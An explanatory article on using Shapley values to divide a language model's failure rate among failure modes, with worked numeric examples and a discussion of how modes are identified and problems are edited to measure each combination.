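# Shapley-value attribution of model failures to failure modes, and the cost of computing it

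## The Shapley value as a way to share out a model's failures

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a group's joint result among its members. Each member's share depends on how much the result changes when that member joins. Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953. Machine-learning researchers have since used it to work out what an input feature, a training example or one model in an ensemble contributes, and *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) surveys these uses.

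The Shapley value can also divide blame. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, get some reasoning problems wrong, often through more than one mistake at once. In *TRUE*, Yang (2026) treats recurring kinds of mistake as the members of the group and gives each a share of the model's failures. This requires results for every combination of these kinds. The number of combinations doubles with each kind added, and Yang stopped at five kinds.

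### What a failure mode is

Yang calls a recurring kind of mistake a failure mode and defines it as a minimal structural condition that makes a wrong answer more likely. One example from logic puzzles is "overlooking constraints". For any given problem and line of reasoning, the condition either holds or doesn't. It must be recognisable in the problem or the reasoning, and it must be possible to switch it on and off by editing the problem. Yang also requires a mode to be "locally minimal" in influence, which presumably rules out bundling several conditions into one.

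Being able to switch a failure mode on or off matters most here, because Shapley attribution compares the model's results with and without each mode. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which describes an automated search for model weaknesses, defines a failure mode differently, as a set of failed cases on which the model fails consistently. That definition is sensible for mapping where a model is weak, but nobody can remove a set of failed cases from a problem to see whether the model then gets it right. From here on, "failure mode" therefore means a condition in Yang's sense, F is the set of modes under study, and K is the number of modes in F.

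### Why counting mistakes misleads

Tagging each wrong answer with the failure modes it shows and counting the tags doesn't establish which modes caused the errors, though it is the obvious way to rank them. Suppose a model gets 100 answers wrong, of which 70 show an overlooked constraint, 60 show an arithmetic slip, and 30 show both. We can't tell from these counts whether the 30 would have been right without the slip, without the overlooked constraint, or only without both. The counts also leave out the right answers. If nearly every problem in the set contains some condition, nearly every wrong answer will show it too, even if it does no harm.

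Researchers in object detection, where a program draws boxes around the things in a picture and labels them, met a version of this problem years earlier. A box can be in the wrong place and also have the wrong label. In *TIDE*, Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020) objected that an older scheme counted such boxes as wrong labels, which distorted the figures for both kinds of error. They put these double errors in a separate category. That works for two kinds of error, but five or ten would require a category for every combination, and the categories would still give only counts.

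Bolya and colleagues distrusted error counts for another reason. Detectors attach a confidence to each box, and a false alarm with low confidence lowers the overall score less than a confident one. They wanted to know how much each type of error lowered the score, which can be measured directly by correcting all the errors of that type on paper and seeing how far the score rises.

### Fixing errors in sequence

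The evaluation toolkit for COCO, a standard collection of test images, already did something similar, but in sequence. It corrected one type of error after another, keeping each correction, until the score reached 100. The gains therefore added up exactly to the difference between the detector's original score and 100.

The contributions also depend on the order in which errors are corrected. Bolya and colleagues took the output of a detector called Mask R-CNN and swapped two steps, the correction of wrong labels and the correction of background errors (boxes around no particular object). The detections and the errors stayed the same, but the apparent contribution of background errors shrank drastically, while every other type's grew. COCO's toolkit corrected background errors second to last, and the sequential method gives much more weight to errors corrected late. Other researchers who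 used the toolkit had concluded that background errors mattered far more than the rest, which Bolya and colleagues call dubious.

The credit for removing errors depends on the order of removal partly because the score depends on precision, the fraction of a detector's boxes that are correct. A detector with 50 correct boxes and 100 false alarms has a precision of 33%. Removing 50 false alarms raises it to 50%, and removing the other 50 raises it to 100%. The second batch therefore gets three times as much credit as the first, even though the two are identical.

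*TIDE* corrects each type alone, always starting from the original detector, so the order no longer matters. But the separate gains need not add up to the whole distance. Bolya and colleagues argue that this trade-off is worthwhile, because no engineer removes all the misplaced boxes before starting on the wrong labels, so a gain measured from that state is of no practical use. It's a fair argument, and it also counts against the Shapley value, which averages over many such states. Someone choosing the next repair can probably do without a total, but dividing the whole failure rate among its causes requires one.

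The Shapley value averages each contribution over all possible orders, so the shares still add up to the total but no longer depend on an arbitrary choice of order. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) applies it to loan-loss forecasts for this reason. Three component models jointly produce the forecast, and each one's share of the forecast error should not depend on which model an analyst swapped in first.

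### The definition, on three modes

Write S for a subset of the modes, and v(S) for the model's failure rate when exactly the modes in S are present and the others are absent. Game theorists call S a coalition and v the value function or characteristic function. Here is a made-up model with three failure modes, A, B and C:

| Modes present | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
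| Failure rate v(S), % | 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 52 | 20 | 60 |

With no mode present, the model still fails on 10% of problems, and those failures can't be attributed to any mode. The Shapley value therefore shares out only the rise from 10% to 60%, which is 50 percentage points. Textbooks usually assume v(none) = 0, and *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* meets this assumption by subtracting the baseline from every entry. The subtraction doesn't change the Shapley values, because they depend only on differences between entries.

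(Yang writes v(S) as prediction correctness, the opposite of a failure rate. Taken literally, that would give a harmful mode a negative share. Using the failure rate reverses the sign, so that more harm means a larger positive number.)

The marginal contribution of a mode i to a subset S that lacks it is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in the failure rate when i joins S. Mode A adds 20 points to a problem with no other modes and 40 points to one that already has B. Which figure counts depends on who came first, so list all six orders in which the three modes could arrive and write down what each adds on arrival:

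| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 8 | 22 |
| B, A, C | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 32 | 8 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Mean | 32 | 11 | 7 |

Every row adds up to 50 because every order starts at 10% and ends at 60%. The orders differ only in how they divide that rise among A, B and C. The means therefore also add up to 50. These means are the Shapley values, with φ = 32 points for A, 11 for B and 7 for C. An analyst using a single order could have given B as few as 0 points or as many as 30, depending on the order.

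As a formula, with π running over all K! orders and P standing for the modes that come before i in that order:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{K!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

Many orders repeat the same comparison. In both orders that start with A, for instance, A joins the empty subset. Collecting the repeats gives the subset form, which is the one Yang uses:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(K-|S|-1)!}{K!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

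The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the modes in S come before i. The modes in S can be ordered in |S|! ways, and the ones after i in (K − |S| − 1)! ways. With three modes, the fraction is 1/3 for the empty subset, 1/6 for each single mode and 1/3 for the pair. For A, the weighted sum is 20/3 + 40/6 + 32/6 + 40/3 = 32, as before.

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Here, "at random" means that all coalition sizes, from none of the other modes to all of them, are equally likely, and so are all coalitions of the same size. Tossing a coin to decide whether to include each of the other modes would favour medium-sized coalitions and generally give different numbers.

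### The four axioms

There are other ways to average marginal contributions. The usual reason for choosing the Shapley value is that it is provably the only method that meets a short list of conditions for a fair division.

*Efficiency* means that the shares add up to the whole rise in the failure rate, v(F) − v(none). *Symmetry* means that two modes get equal shares if they add the same amount to every subset that contains neither. B and C each add 10 points alone, but they add 30 and 22 points respectively when only A is present, so symmetry does not require them to get equal shares. The *null player* condition gives a share of zero to any mode that never changes the failure rate. It does not apply to C, which adds nothing once B is present but adds 22 points when only A is present.

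*Additivity* applies when the model's failures on two sets of test problems are counted under every combination of modes. A mode's share of the failures in the pooled set must equal the sum of its shares in the two sets. For failure rates on equally large sets, the pooled share is the mean of the two shares. Rozemberczki and colleagues call this condition linearity, while *Advances in Value Theory*, a game-theory text, calls it additivity.

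Shapley's original paper, *A value for n-person games* (reissued online by Cambridge University Press in 2009), determines the value uniquely from only three axioms. It needs no separate null player axiom because its efficiency axiom already includes that condition, as the list in Sobolev's encyclopedia entry, *Shapley value*, shows. Shapley's version of efficiency requires any group of modes that accounts for all the changes in v to divide the whole rise among its own members. If mode i never changes v, then F and F without i are both such groups. Both divide the same total, so i gets zero.

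The example can illustrate the idea of the uniqueness proof. We split the rise in the failure rate into pieces, one for each group of modes, where a group's piece is its joint effect minus the pieces of all the smaller groups inside it. The pieces for A, B and C alone are 20, 10 and 10 points. A and B together raise the failure rate by 50 points, and their separate effects add up to 30, so the pair's piece is +20. The piece for A and C is +12. B and C together raise the rate by only 10 points, and their separate effects add up to 20, so their piece is −10. These six pieces total 62, but the actual rise is 50, so the piece for all three modes together is −12. The pieces for pairs and larger groups are interactions, the parts of joint effects that are not sums of separate effects.

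In each piece, modes outside the group are null players and get nothing. Modes inside it are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and efficiency fixes the sum of those shares. By additivity, each mode's total is the sum of its shares across the pieces, so only one division is possible. A gets 20 + 10 + 6 − 4 = 32, B gets 10 + 10 − 5 − 4 = 11, and C gets 10 + 6 − 5 − 4 = 7.

The theorem applies only once v has been chosen. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that explain single predictions, write that the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based work. They also argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions. With failure modes, two researchers who make mode A "present" by editing problems in different ways may get different tables of values for v, and both resulting sets of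 shares will satisfy the axioms.

### Two simpler scores

Computing φ takes the whole table, but two simpler scores use only part of it. The add-one score of a mode is the rise in the failure rate when that mode alone is present, v({i}) − v(none). The remove-one score is the drop in the failure rate when that mode alone is removed from the full set, v(F) − v(F without i). *TIDE* in effect measures the remove-one score, since it starts from a detector with all its errors and corrects one type.

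| Score | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-one | 20 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Remove-one | 40 | 8 | 0 | 48 |
| Shapley value | 32 | 11 | 7 | 50 |

Add-one scores sum to 40 rather than 50 because they leave out every interaction, and the interactions here total 20 + 12 − 10 − 12 = 10 points. Remove-one scores count each interaction more than once. Removing A also removes the piece it shares with B, and so does removing B, so each pair's piece counts twice and the piece for all three counts three times. The remove-one scores therefore sum to 40 + 2 × 22 − 3 × 12 = 48, which is close to 50 only by coincidence.

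The individual scores can mislead more than their sums do. C looks harmless on the remove-one score, even though it raises the failure rate from 30% to 52% on problems that already contain A. B and C look equally bad on the add-one score. The Shapley value includes both scores. In this example, it gives a third of the weight to a mode's contribution when it is added first (the add-one score), a third to its contribution when it is added last (the remove-one score), and a third to the average of the cases in between.

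*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a starker case, in which an AI agent carries out a task in steps and the run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. Testing each step while the other stays wrong makes each look fully responsible, so the effects add up to about 2, twice the failure there is to explain. Testing each step while re-running the other gives effects near 0 for both. The Shapley value gives each step 0.5.

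The Shapley value also gives two causes a half each when either alone is enough to produce the failure. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) applies the value to checklists on which an output must pass every check. Suppose an output fails two checks. As checks are added one at a time, the verdict changes from pass to fail at the first of these two. Each comes first in half the orders, so each gets 0.5. Equal scores of 0.5 can therefore mean either that both causes were necessary, so repairing one fixes the failure, or that either was sufficient, so both must be repaired. Telling these cases apart requires the table of v(S), or at least the add-one and remove-one scores alongside φ.

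## How wrong answers are turned into a short list of failure modes

The example above started from three known modes. With a real model, someone first has to find the modes in the wrong answers, and a condition left off the list can't receive a share. Yang uses a language model for most of this work.

### From a wrong answer to a candidate mode

A language model (GPT-4o-mini in Yang's experiments) first sorts the test problems into small groups with similar solution patterns. Each group gets its own list of failure modes. Yang studies six groups, two from each of three benchmarks: algebra and prealgebra from MATH, logical and spatial-temporal puzzles from BBH, and simple functions and loops from CRUXEval, which tests whether a model can follow a short computer program.

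Within a group, the language model compares each wrong line of reasoning with a reference solution and looks for the steps where they differ. For example, suppose a shop sells pencils for 40 cents each, with 25% off orders of more than 20, and a customer buys 24. The reference solution multiplies to get $9.60, then subtracts the discount to get $7.20. A model that answers $9.60 departs from the reference solution at the second step.

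For each such divergence, the language model writes a candidate description that names the part of the reasoning that went wrong, the words in the problem that were involved, and a supposed cause. In this example, those might be the discount step, the phrase "25% off orders of more than 20", and a tendency to ignore rules that apply only under a condition. Another wrong answer might charge a driver for five hours of parking when the first hour is free. Its description would be worded differently but identify much the same mistake. Yang therefore merges descriptions with similar meanings, and each merged set becomes one failure mode.

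Yang uses "clustering" for two kinds of grouping. One groups test problems with similar solutions into problem clusters. The other, merging, groups descriptions of errors, and normally yields several merged sets per problem cluster. If a problem cluster contains unrelated problems, its failure rates average over tasks with little in common. Poor merging changes the list of failure modes, and splitting one mode into two also changes the Shapley values of the others.

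### Why a mode must be identifiable, manipulable and minimal

Yang requires a mode to be *identifiable* because someone has to file every test problem under the right combination of modes. In the earlier example, the failure rate is 30% with A alone and 60% with A and B. Suppose there are 100 problems of each kind, and a grader overlooks B in half of those that contain both. The 50 misfiled problems raise the measured failure rate for A alone from 30% to 40%.

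A mode must also be *manipulable* because some combinations of modes rarely occur in existing test sets. If two modes always occur together, counting cannot separate their effects, but editing might.

Yang gives no test for the third requirement, that a mode be *locally minimal*. The requirement is needed because if a mode were "long problems with percentages", nobody could tell from its share whether the length or the percentages caused the failures. Also, if two modes have an ingredient in common, an editor may be unable to remove one and leave the other intact, in which case some of the 2^K combinations can't exist.

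Some of Yang's modes do not fit these requirements well. An earlier version of the paper lists "Multi-step Calculations" as a mode within a problem cluster called "Multi-step Arithmetic", but a problem without multi-step calculations would hardly belong in that cluster. "Area Calculation", from the prealgebra cluster, looks more like a topic than a condition, because removing the area calculation from an area problem makes it a different problem.

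"Unit Conversion Errors" describes a mistake, but an editor can only add the need to convert units to a problem, not make the model convert them wrongly. The mode that Yang switches on and off is therefore presumably the need to convert. The distinction matters because an answer with a conversion error is nearly always wrong, whereas a model may correctly solve most problems that require a conversion.

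### Clusters of failures in *ProbeLLM*

*ProbeLLM* generates new test problems instead of starting from a fixed set of wrong answers. Some are on unfamiliar topics, and others are small variations on problems the model has already failed. The method runs 100 of these trials for each of five benchmarks. GPT-5.2 then compares each wrong answer with the correct one and describes the error.

The next step joins each failure's problem and error description into one text and converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Using the problem alone would mostly group failures by topic. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then groups failures that lie in dense regions of the embedding space and leaves isolated ones unassigned.

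GPT-5.2 or another language model describes each cluster from a few typical failures at its centre and some failures at its edge. Each edge failure is paired with the most similar problem that the target model answered correctly. These pairs are also useful for attribution, because the difference between a failed problem and a near-identical one that the model solved is a good candidate for a condition to switch on and off. But *ProbeLLM* uses the pairs only to write better descriptions, and doesn't test whether the difference causes the failure.

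*ProbeLLM* reports cluster counts for four models, with 10 to 19 clusters per model and an average of about 11 to 14 failures per cluster. Across five models, the method left 32% to 51% of cases unassigned, so many failures may have no recurring pattern that it can detect. In a Shapley analysis, most of these failures would go into the baseline.

### Error categories in *ErrorAtlas*

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) covers far more models. Its method, ErrorMap, gives a language model the problem, any reference answer and, where possible, correct answers from other models. The language model lists what a correct solution needs, checks the wrong answer against that list, and writes a short label for the first major error. It then builds categories from batches of labels, revises them as more batches arrive, and assigns every label to a category. Repeating the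 process inside a category produces subcategories.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied ErrorMap to 83 models and 35 datasets, sampling about 10% of the failures, or roughly 7,000. The result, ErrorAtlas, has 17 top-level categories. The most common is "Missing Required Element", with 15.6% of the errors. Running ErrorMap on a single benchmark, MMLU-Pro, produced five categories.

They label only the first major error because later steps are likely to inherit it. This is reasonable for a catalogue, but it discards the joint causes that Shapley attribution is meant to handle. One of their examples is to find all positive whole numbers that satisfy a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. The solutions are the three orderings of 10, 10 and 1. A Gemini model found all three in its working but gave only one as its final answer. It also never checked the cases where the largest number is 9. The language model that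 analysed the answer identified both faults and labelled the error "Incomplete solution set".

Only one of those faults made the answer wrong. No solution has 9 as its largest number, so checking those cases would not have changed the answer. Simple arithmetic shows this here, but finding out which fault matters generally requires correcting one and leaving the other in place.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues validated the categories mainly by showing another language model errors, each with its assigned category and a random alternative. The model chose the assigned category 92% of the time, but this is a fairly easy test, since a random alternative will often be plainly wrong. They also compared their results on MMLU-Pro with a manual analysis of GPT-4o's errors and found similar proportions in each category, though two sets of labels can have similar proportions and still disagree about individual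 answers.

### Categories are not yet causes

An error category describes what is visibly wrong with an answer, but a single failure mode can cause different kinds of errors. A long problem statement might lead a model to skip a constraint in one answer and miscopy a number in another, so the same failure mode would appear in two categories. A category such as "Computation Error" could also mix failures caused by large numbers with failures caused by percentages.

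*ProbeLLM* and ErrorMap therefore yield candidates for attribution rather than modes in Yang's sense. Some ErrorAtlas categories would need a lot of work before they could serve as such modes. For example, one can't add "Inappropriate Refusal" to a mathematics problem, but one could add wording that tends to provoke refusals.

The category counts aren't directly comparable either, because Yang's five modes belong to one problem cluster, *ProbeLLM*'s 10 to 19 clusters belong to one model across five benchmarks, and ErrorAtlas's 17 categories span dozens of models. Still, they suggest that five is a low limit for anything broader than one type of problem. Exact attribution needs 32 combinations for five modes and 131,072 for 17.

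### Whether different judges see the same failure

All three methods rely on a language model's judgement of what went wrong. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) tested how reliable such judgements are for one category, "Compositional Collapse", in which a model identifies a necessary part of a problem, then drops or misuses it.

Twelve models attempted 22 grade-school word problems, built from only eight templates, in up to eleven languages. This gave 2,316 usable records, 1,546 of them failures. The same judge, Claude Sonnet 5, read every answer and checked separately for evidence of each failure category. One main category was "Reasoning Drift", in which the early steps are right but a later error spreads through the rest.

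In 50.1% of the failures, the judge found evidence for more than one category, nearly always collapse and drift. But Beesetty's classifier gave each failure a single label by checking the categories in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. Collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models when it was checked first, but drift was the most common in eleven of them when drift was checked first. Across all possible orders, collapse accounted for between 26.4% and 76.4% of failures. The results of COCO's toolkit also depended on the order when it corrected errors in sequence.

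Shapley attribution doesn't need a single label per failure, so it avoids this problem. But it needs collapse and drift to be separate conditions, and their high overlap casts some doubt on that. A model that starts well and then drops part of the problem seems to fit both definitions. If no edit can produce one without the other, they are probably the same mode.

Beesetty then asked native speakers of all eleven languages to review 179 answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, measured how well they agreed with the judge. It was 0.932 on whether an answer was correct but 0.093 on whether a wrong answer showed collapse. Of the 142 wrong answers in the collapse comparison, 56 were labeled as collapse by the judge alone and 14 by the human reviewer alone.

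A second group of native speakers applied the collapse label fairly consistently with the first, so the category is not too vague to label. On the 121 answers where both groups gave a definite verdict, they agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.659, though they still disagreed on 20 answers. Neither group's kappa with the judge exceeded 0.094. Both groups had read the same illustrative example, which may have helped them agree.

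The judge's instructions caused most of the problem. When Beesetty gave Claude Sonnet 5 the instructions written for the human reviewers, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the 106 answers where both gave a definite verdict. The original prompt used a broader definition and asked the judge to search every answer for every failure category, which may have made it more likely to find a failure. It also lacked the example. Beesetty can't say which of these differences mattered most.

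This evidence covers one category, one judge and simple arithmetic problems, and Beesetty presents its wider relevance as a hypothesis. It is still a serious warning for Yang's method, in which a language model's description determines the modes. Yang checks whether repeated runs find similar modes, but a poorly prompted judge can make the same mistake every time.

### A translation error that looked like a reasoning failure

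The judge reported collapse 1.81 times as often as the first group of reviewers. Beesetty traced much of this gap to one pair of problems about spotted puppies. In the English text, Ibrahim's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots". The Bengali and Chinese translations left out the spots.

The reference answer, 89%, counts Ibrahim's 702 puppies as spotted. Without that detail, the text supports 11%, which many models answered. No model got either problem right in Bengali or Chinese. The judge recorded collapse in 27 of the 32 reviewed answers to these problems in the two languages, while the two groups of native speakers recorded it in 4 and 8. When Beesetty excluded the puppy problems in every language, the judge recorded collapse only 1.17 times as often as the reviewers.

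An automatic check for translation errors had missed the fault because it compared only the numbers, and those were all still there.

A fault like this could be especially harmful in Yang's method, which looks for steps where the model departs from the reference solution. If the reference is wrong for the problem as written, a model that reasons correctly will depart from it, and many models may do so at the same step, which would look like an unusually clear failure mode. Editing the problem might not expose the mistake either, because Yang uses the reference procedure to recompute the correct answers to edited problems.

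### What happens to a mode left off the list

Yang cuts the list to five "high-impact" modes for each problem cluster before measuring their effects. According to the earlier version of the paper, a language model picks the modes it rates most likely to change the outcome when an editor adds or removes them. The model is therefore predicting the quantity that the Shapley value is supposed to measure. If it leaves out an important mode, attribution can't correct the mistake, because it compares only the modes on the list.

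The effect of an omitted mode doesn't disappear. Return to the example with modes A, B and C, and suppose an analyst lists only A and B. The result then depends on where C happens to occur in the test problems:

| Analysis | Baseline failure rate, % | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three modes listed | 10 | 32 | 11 | 7 |
| C omitted, absent from every problem | 10 | 30 | 20 | – |
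| C omitted, present in half the problems | 15 | 33 | 12 | – |
| C omitted, present in every problem | 20 | 36 | 4 | – |
| C omitted, present exactly when A is | 10 | 41 | 9 | – |

(Each row adds up to 60 because the failure rate with A and B present is 60% whether or not C is there. With other numbers, the total could change too. The third row assumes that C is equally common under every combination of A and B.)

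B's share ranges from 4 to 20 points, even though the model is the same. B adds 30 points to problems that already contain A, but only 8 if they also contain C. If no problem contains C, the analysis measures only the larger effect. If every problem contains C, its separate effect of 10 points is counted in the baseline, and the joint effect of A and C is credited entirely to A.

The last row is perhaps the most worrying in practice. An editor who adds a discount rule to a problem also makes it longer. If length is a failure mode but isn't on the list, its effect is attributed to the discount rule.

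An analyst cannot detect the omission from the shares alone, because they always add up to the measured rise. A high baseline can be a warning sign, but in two of the four rows with C omitted, the baseline is the same as in the full analysis.

The five modes chosen also vary with the sample. When Yang repeated the procedure on subsamples of 5 to 40 problems, the average overlap between lists was as low as 0.59. Overlap here is the number of modes two lists share divided by the number of distinct modes across both. Two lists of five score 0.67 if they share four modes and 0.43 if they share three. So a modest change of sample can replace one or two of the five modes, and so change which omitted effects are counted in the baseline or credited to other modes. An analyst could test for this by adding a discarded mode and checking whether the other modes' shares change, though each added mode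 doubles the number of combinations.

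## How the failure rate is measured with a chosen set of modes present

After listing the failure modes, an analyst needs the failure rate v(S) for every subset S of them. Ordinary test sets lack many of these combinations, so Yang edits problems to create them.

Yang injects one or more failure modes into problems the model solved, and removes or simplifies the conditions that match the modes in problems it failed. If an edit changes a problem's numbers or structure, Yang recomputes the correct answer with the reference solution procedure. Yang then adds the edited problems to the originals, runs the model on the enlarged test set, and computes v(S) from the model's results on the problems with combination S.

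### One problem in four versions

Here is an example problem: "A baker needs 24 kg of flour. A shop sells it in 2 kg bags at $5 each. How much does she pay?" Mode R is a rule that applies only under a condition, and mode U is the need to convert units.

| Modes present | Change to the text | Correct answer | Failure rate v(S), % |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | $60 | 6 |
| R | adds "The shop takes 25% off orders of ten or more bags" | $45 | 20 |
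| U | "2 kg bags" becomes "2,000 g bags" | $60 | 10 |
| R, U | both changes | $45 | 34 |

Suppose these invented failure rates come from 100 problems of this kind, each written in all four versions. R adds 14 points alone and 24 when U is present, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 19. U adds 4 points alone and 14 when R is present, so its Shapley value is 9. The two values sum to the total rise of 28 points.

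Unlike U, R changes the correct answer. Suppose all 20 wrong answers to version R came from ignoring the discount. If the analyst forgets to change the expected answer from $60, those 20 count as right and the 80 correct ones count as wrong, so the measured failure rate is 80% instead of 20%.

Rerunning the original reference procedure wouldn't prevent this mistake, because it only divides 24 by 2 and multiplies by 5, with no step for a discount. It works with new numbers, but someone has to extend it when an edit adds a rule. For a different experiment, Yang gets new answers by combining a language model's reasoning with tools such as a calculator. A calculator can confirm that 75% of 60 is 45, but not that the discount applies.

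### Which problems receive which edits

One way to look for edits that change the result is to inject modes into solved problems and remove them from failed ones. Because solved problems tend to be easier, this can give different combinations of modes different mixes of easy and hard problems.

With a single mode, merging the edited problems with the originals solves this, because every problem then appears with and without the mode. With several modes, a problem may appear in only a few of the combinations. Suppose each easy problem appears with no modes and with both R and U, while each hard one appears with no modes and with R alone. Then v(R) is measured only on hard problems and v(R, U) only on easy ones, so adding U could seem to help the model.

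Reusing the model's original results would cause the opposite error. Suppose a model solves every problem 80% of the time and an edit has no effect. Among the problems the model originally solved, the failure rate rises from 0% to 20% after the edit. Among those it failed, the rate falls from 100% to 20%. Both changes look like the effect of a harmful mode. Writing every problem in every version and running the model again on each avoids both errors but requires many more edits.

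### Edits that change more than the mode

Even a careful edit can make a problem easier or harder for reasons unrelated to the failure mode. In a separate experiment, Yang took one problem from each of ten groups and varied it in ways meant to preserve the solution structure, such as changing a number or a name. The model's success rate on these variants differed from its rate on the group's original problems by an average of 23 percentage points. It solved fewer of the variants than the originals in prealgebra (50% versus 87.5%), but more of them in economics and finance (100% versus 40%).

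Yang describes the two rates as generally close, which seems generous. Some of the gap may be chance, since each group had only about six variants, judging from the percentages, and some starting problems may have been unusually easy or hard. Still, the gap is as large as many of the effects that Yang attributes to failure modes, even though the problems supposedly need the same reasoning.

A dummy edit would help separate the effect of the mode from the effect of editing. For mode R, the analyst could add "The shop opened 25 years ago and has ten or more regular customers", which is about as long as the discount rule and contains the same numbers. If this sentence raises the failure rate as much as the rule does, the rule probably isn't causing the extra failures.

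The analyst could also inject the same mode in several ways. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they estimate how much disease removing a risk factor would prevent. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, consider a population in which everyone's diet score is in the healthiest third. Many different diets would achieve that, and they might not prevent the same number of strokes. Similarly, if three wordings of a discount rule give three different failure rates, then "a rule that applies only under a condition" is too loose a description of what the analyst injected.

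### Combinations that cannot exist

Some modes exclude each other. For example, a question can't ask for both an exact answer and a rounded one. If both requests are on the list of modes, no problem contains every mode, so v(F) is undefined and there is no total to divide among the modes. The analyst has to study the two modes in separate sets or treat them as a single mode.

Other modes can occur only when a particular mode is already present. Suppose R is a discount and X is a second discount applied to the reduced price, and the failure rate is 6% with neither, 20% with R and 45% with both. X can't occur without R, so v(X), the failure rate with X alone, can't be measured. If an analyst assumes that X alone would have no effect, so that v(X) = 6%, R gets 26.5 points and X gets 12.5. Using only the possible order, R and then X, gives 14 points to R and 25 to X. The total is 39 points either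 way, but the mode with the larger share changes.

Ferguson, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues (2016) discuss the same choice for risk factors in *Estimating average attributable fractions with confidence intervals*. If only one order of removal were possible, they would use the shares from that order. If some orders are more plausible than others, they suggest giving those orders more weight. This seems better than inventing a failure rate for a problem that nobody can write. However, the result is no longer the ordinary Shapley value, because the modes don't all have an equal chance of coming first.

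### Mistakes that no edit can switch on

As with "Unit Conversion Errors", an editor can add the need for a step but can't make the model get it wrong.

Sorting the model's answers by whether the mistake appears in the working would group them by something the model did during the test, which may be little more than the failure itself. For conversion mistakes, v(S) would be close to 100% for any S that includes them, but this would not explain why the model made them.

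One could instead write the mistake into the first lines of the model's working and let the model continue from there, much as *Causal Agent Replay* intervenes on the steps of an agent, but that measures something different. Suppose a model makes a conversion mistake in 10% of the problems that need a conversion, that 90% of those mistakes lead to a wrong answer, and that the model otherwise makes no errors. Adding the need to convert raises the failure rate by 9 points, while forcing the mistake raises it by 90. Someone choosing problems for the model to work on needs the 9-point figure, though someone teaching it to check its work may care more about the 90-point figure.

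### The baseline and the sign

The shares add up to v(F) − v(none), so they depend on what counts as a problem with no modes. Yang removes or simplifies the conditions in failed problems, and a simplified problem may be easier than an ordinary one that never contained the mode. In the flour example, if the editor's simpler wording lowers v(none) from 6% to 2%, R's share rises from 19 to 21 points and U's from 9 to 11, although neither mode has become more harmful.

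An error in v(none), the failure rate with no listed mode present, affects every mode's share equally because the empty subset has a weight of 1/K in each share. If v(none) is δ points too low, every share is δ/K points too high, even for a mode that has no effect. Measuring v(none) on unedited problems would be a useful check if enough of them contain no listed mode.

Some conditions have no natural "absent" state. Every problem has a length, so "long" has to mean long compared with something. Epidemiologists often choose a threshold. The doctoral thesis *Attributable fractions used for partitioning risk and evaluating disease prevention* (2008) cites an Italian study that estimated that 15% of breast cancer cases might not have occurred if everyone had consumed at least 3,366 micrograms of beta-carotene a day. A different threshold would generally give a different percentage.

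Yang defines v(S) as correctness but reports positive values for harmful modes, without stating a sign convention. Yang may have counted failures, or counted correct answers while removing modes instead of adding them. Both methods give the same numbers, because removing modes in one order retraces the steps of adding them in the reverse order, and the Shapley value averages over all orders. If Yang took absolute values, however, a mode that helps the model would look harmful.

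Yang calls the published values "enhanced" in the caption without explaining the word, so Yang may have rescaled them. If not, they convert directly into points of added failure rate. For spatial-temporal puzzles in the earlier version of the paper, date calculations and item counts would then get 35 points each and misinterpreted context 2. For multi-step arithmetic, confused percentages would get 22 points, multi-step calculations 17 and unit conversions 11.

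The three shares for spatial-temporal puzzles add up to 72 points, but Yang gives the model's accuracy in that cluster as 75%, a failure rate of 25%. Both figures can be right because the shares divide the rise in failure rate from problems with no modes to problems with all five, and few ordinary problems are likely to contain all five.

### Reweighting problems instead of editing them

An analyst who can't edit problems can sometimes reweight existing results. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, do this for models that perform worse in a new setting than in the one their training data came from. Their method divides the drop in performance among distribution shifts, which take the place of failure modes. A distribution shift is a change in how the data arise, such as an older group of patients or a different relationship between age and blood pressure.

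A subset S now means that the shifts in S have happened and the others haven't. Usually no data exist for such a half-changed world. Zhang and colleagues therefore take cases from the old setting and give more weight to those that would be more common in the half-changed one:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[\ell(x,y)\prod_{d\in S}w_d(x,y)\right],\qquad w_d(x,y)=\frac{p_d^{\text{new}}(x,y)}{p_d^{\text{old}}(x,y)}$$

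Here ℓ is the model's loss on a case, which for a failure rate is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Each p_d is the probability of one variable given its direct causes. (Zhang and colleagues also subtract the average loss in the old setting, so that v(none) is zero.)

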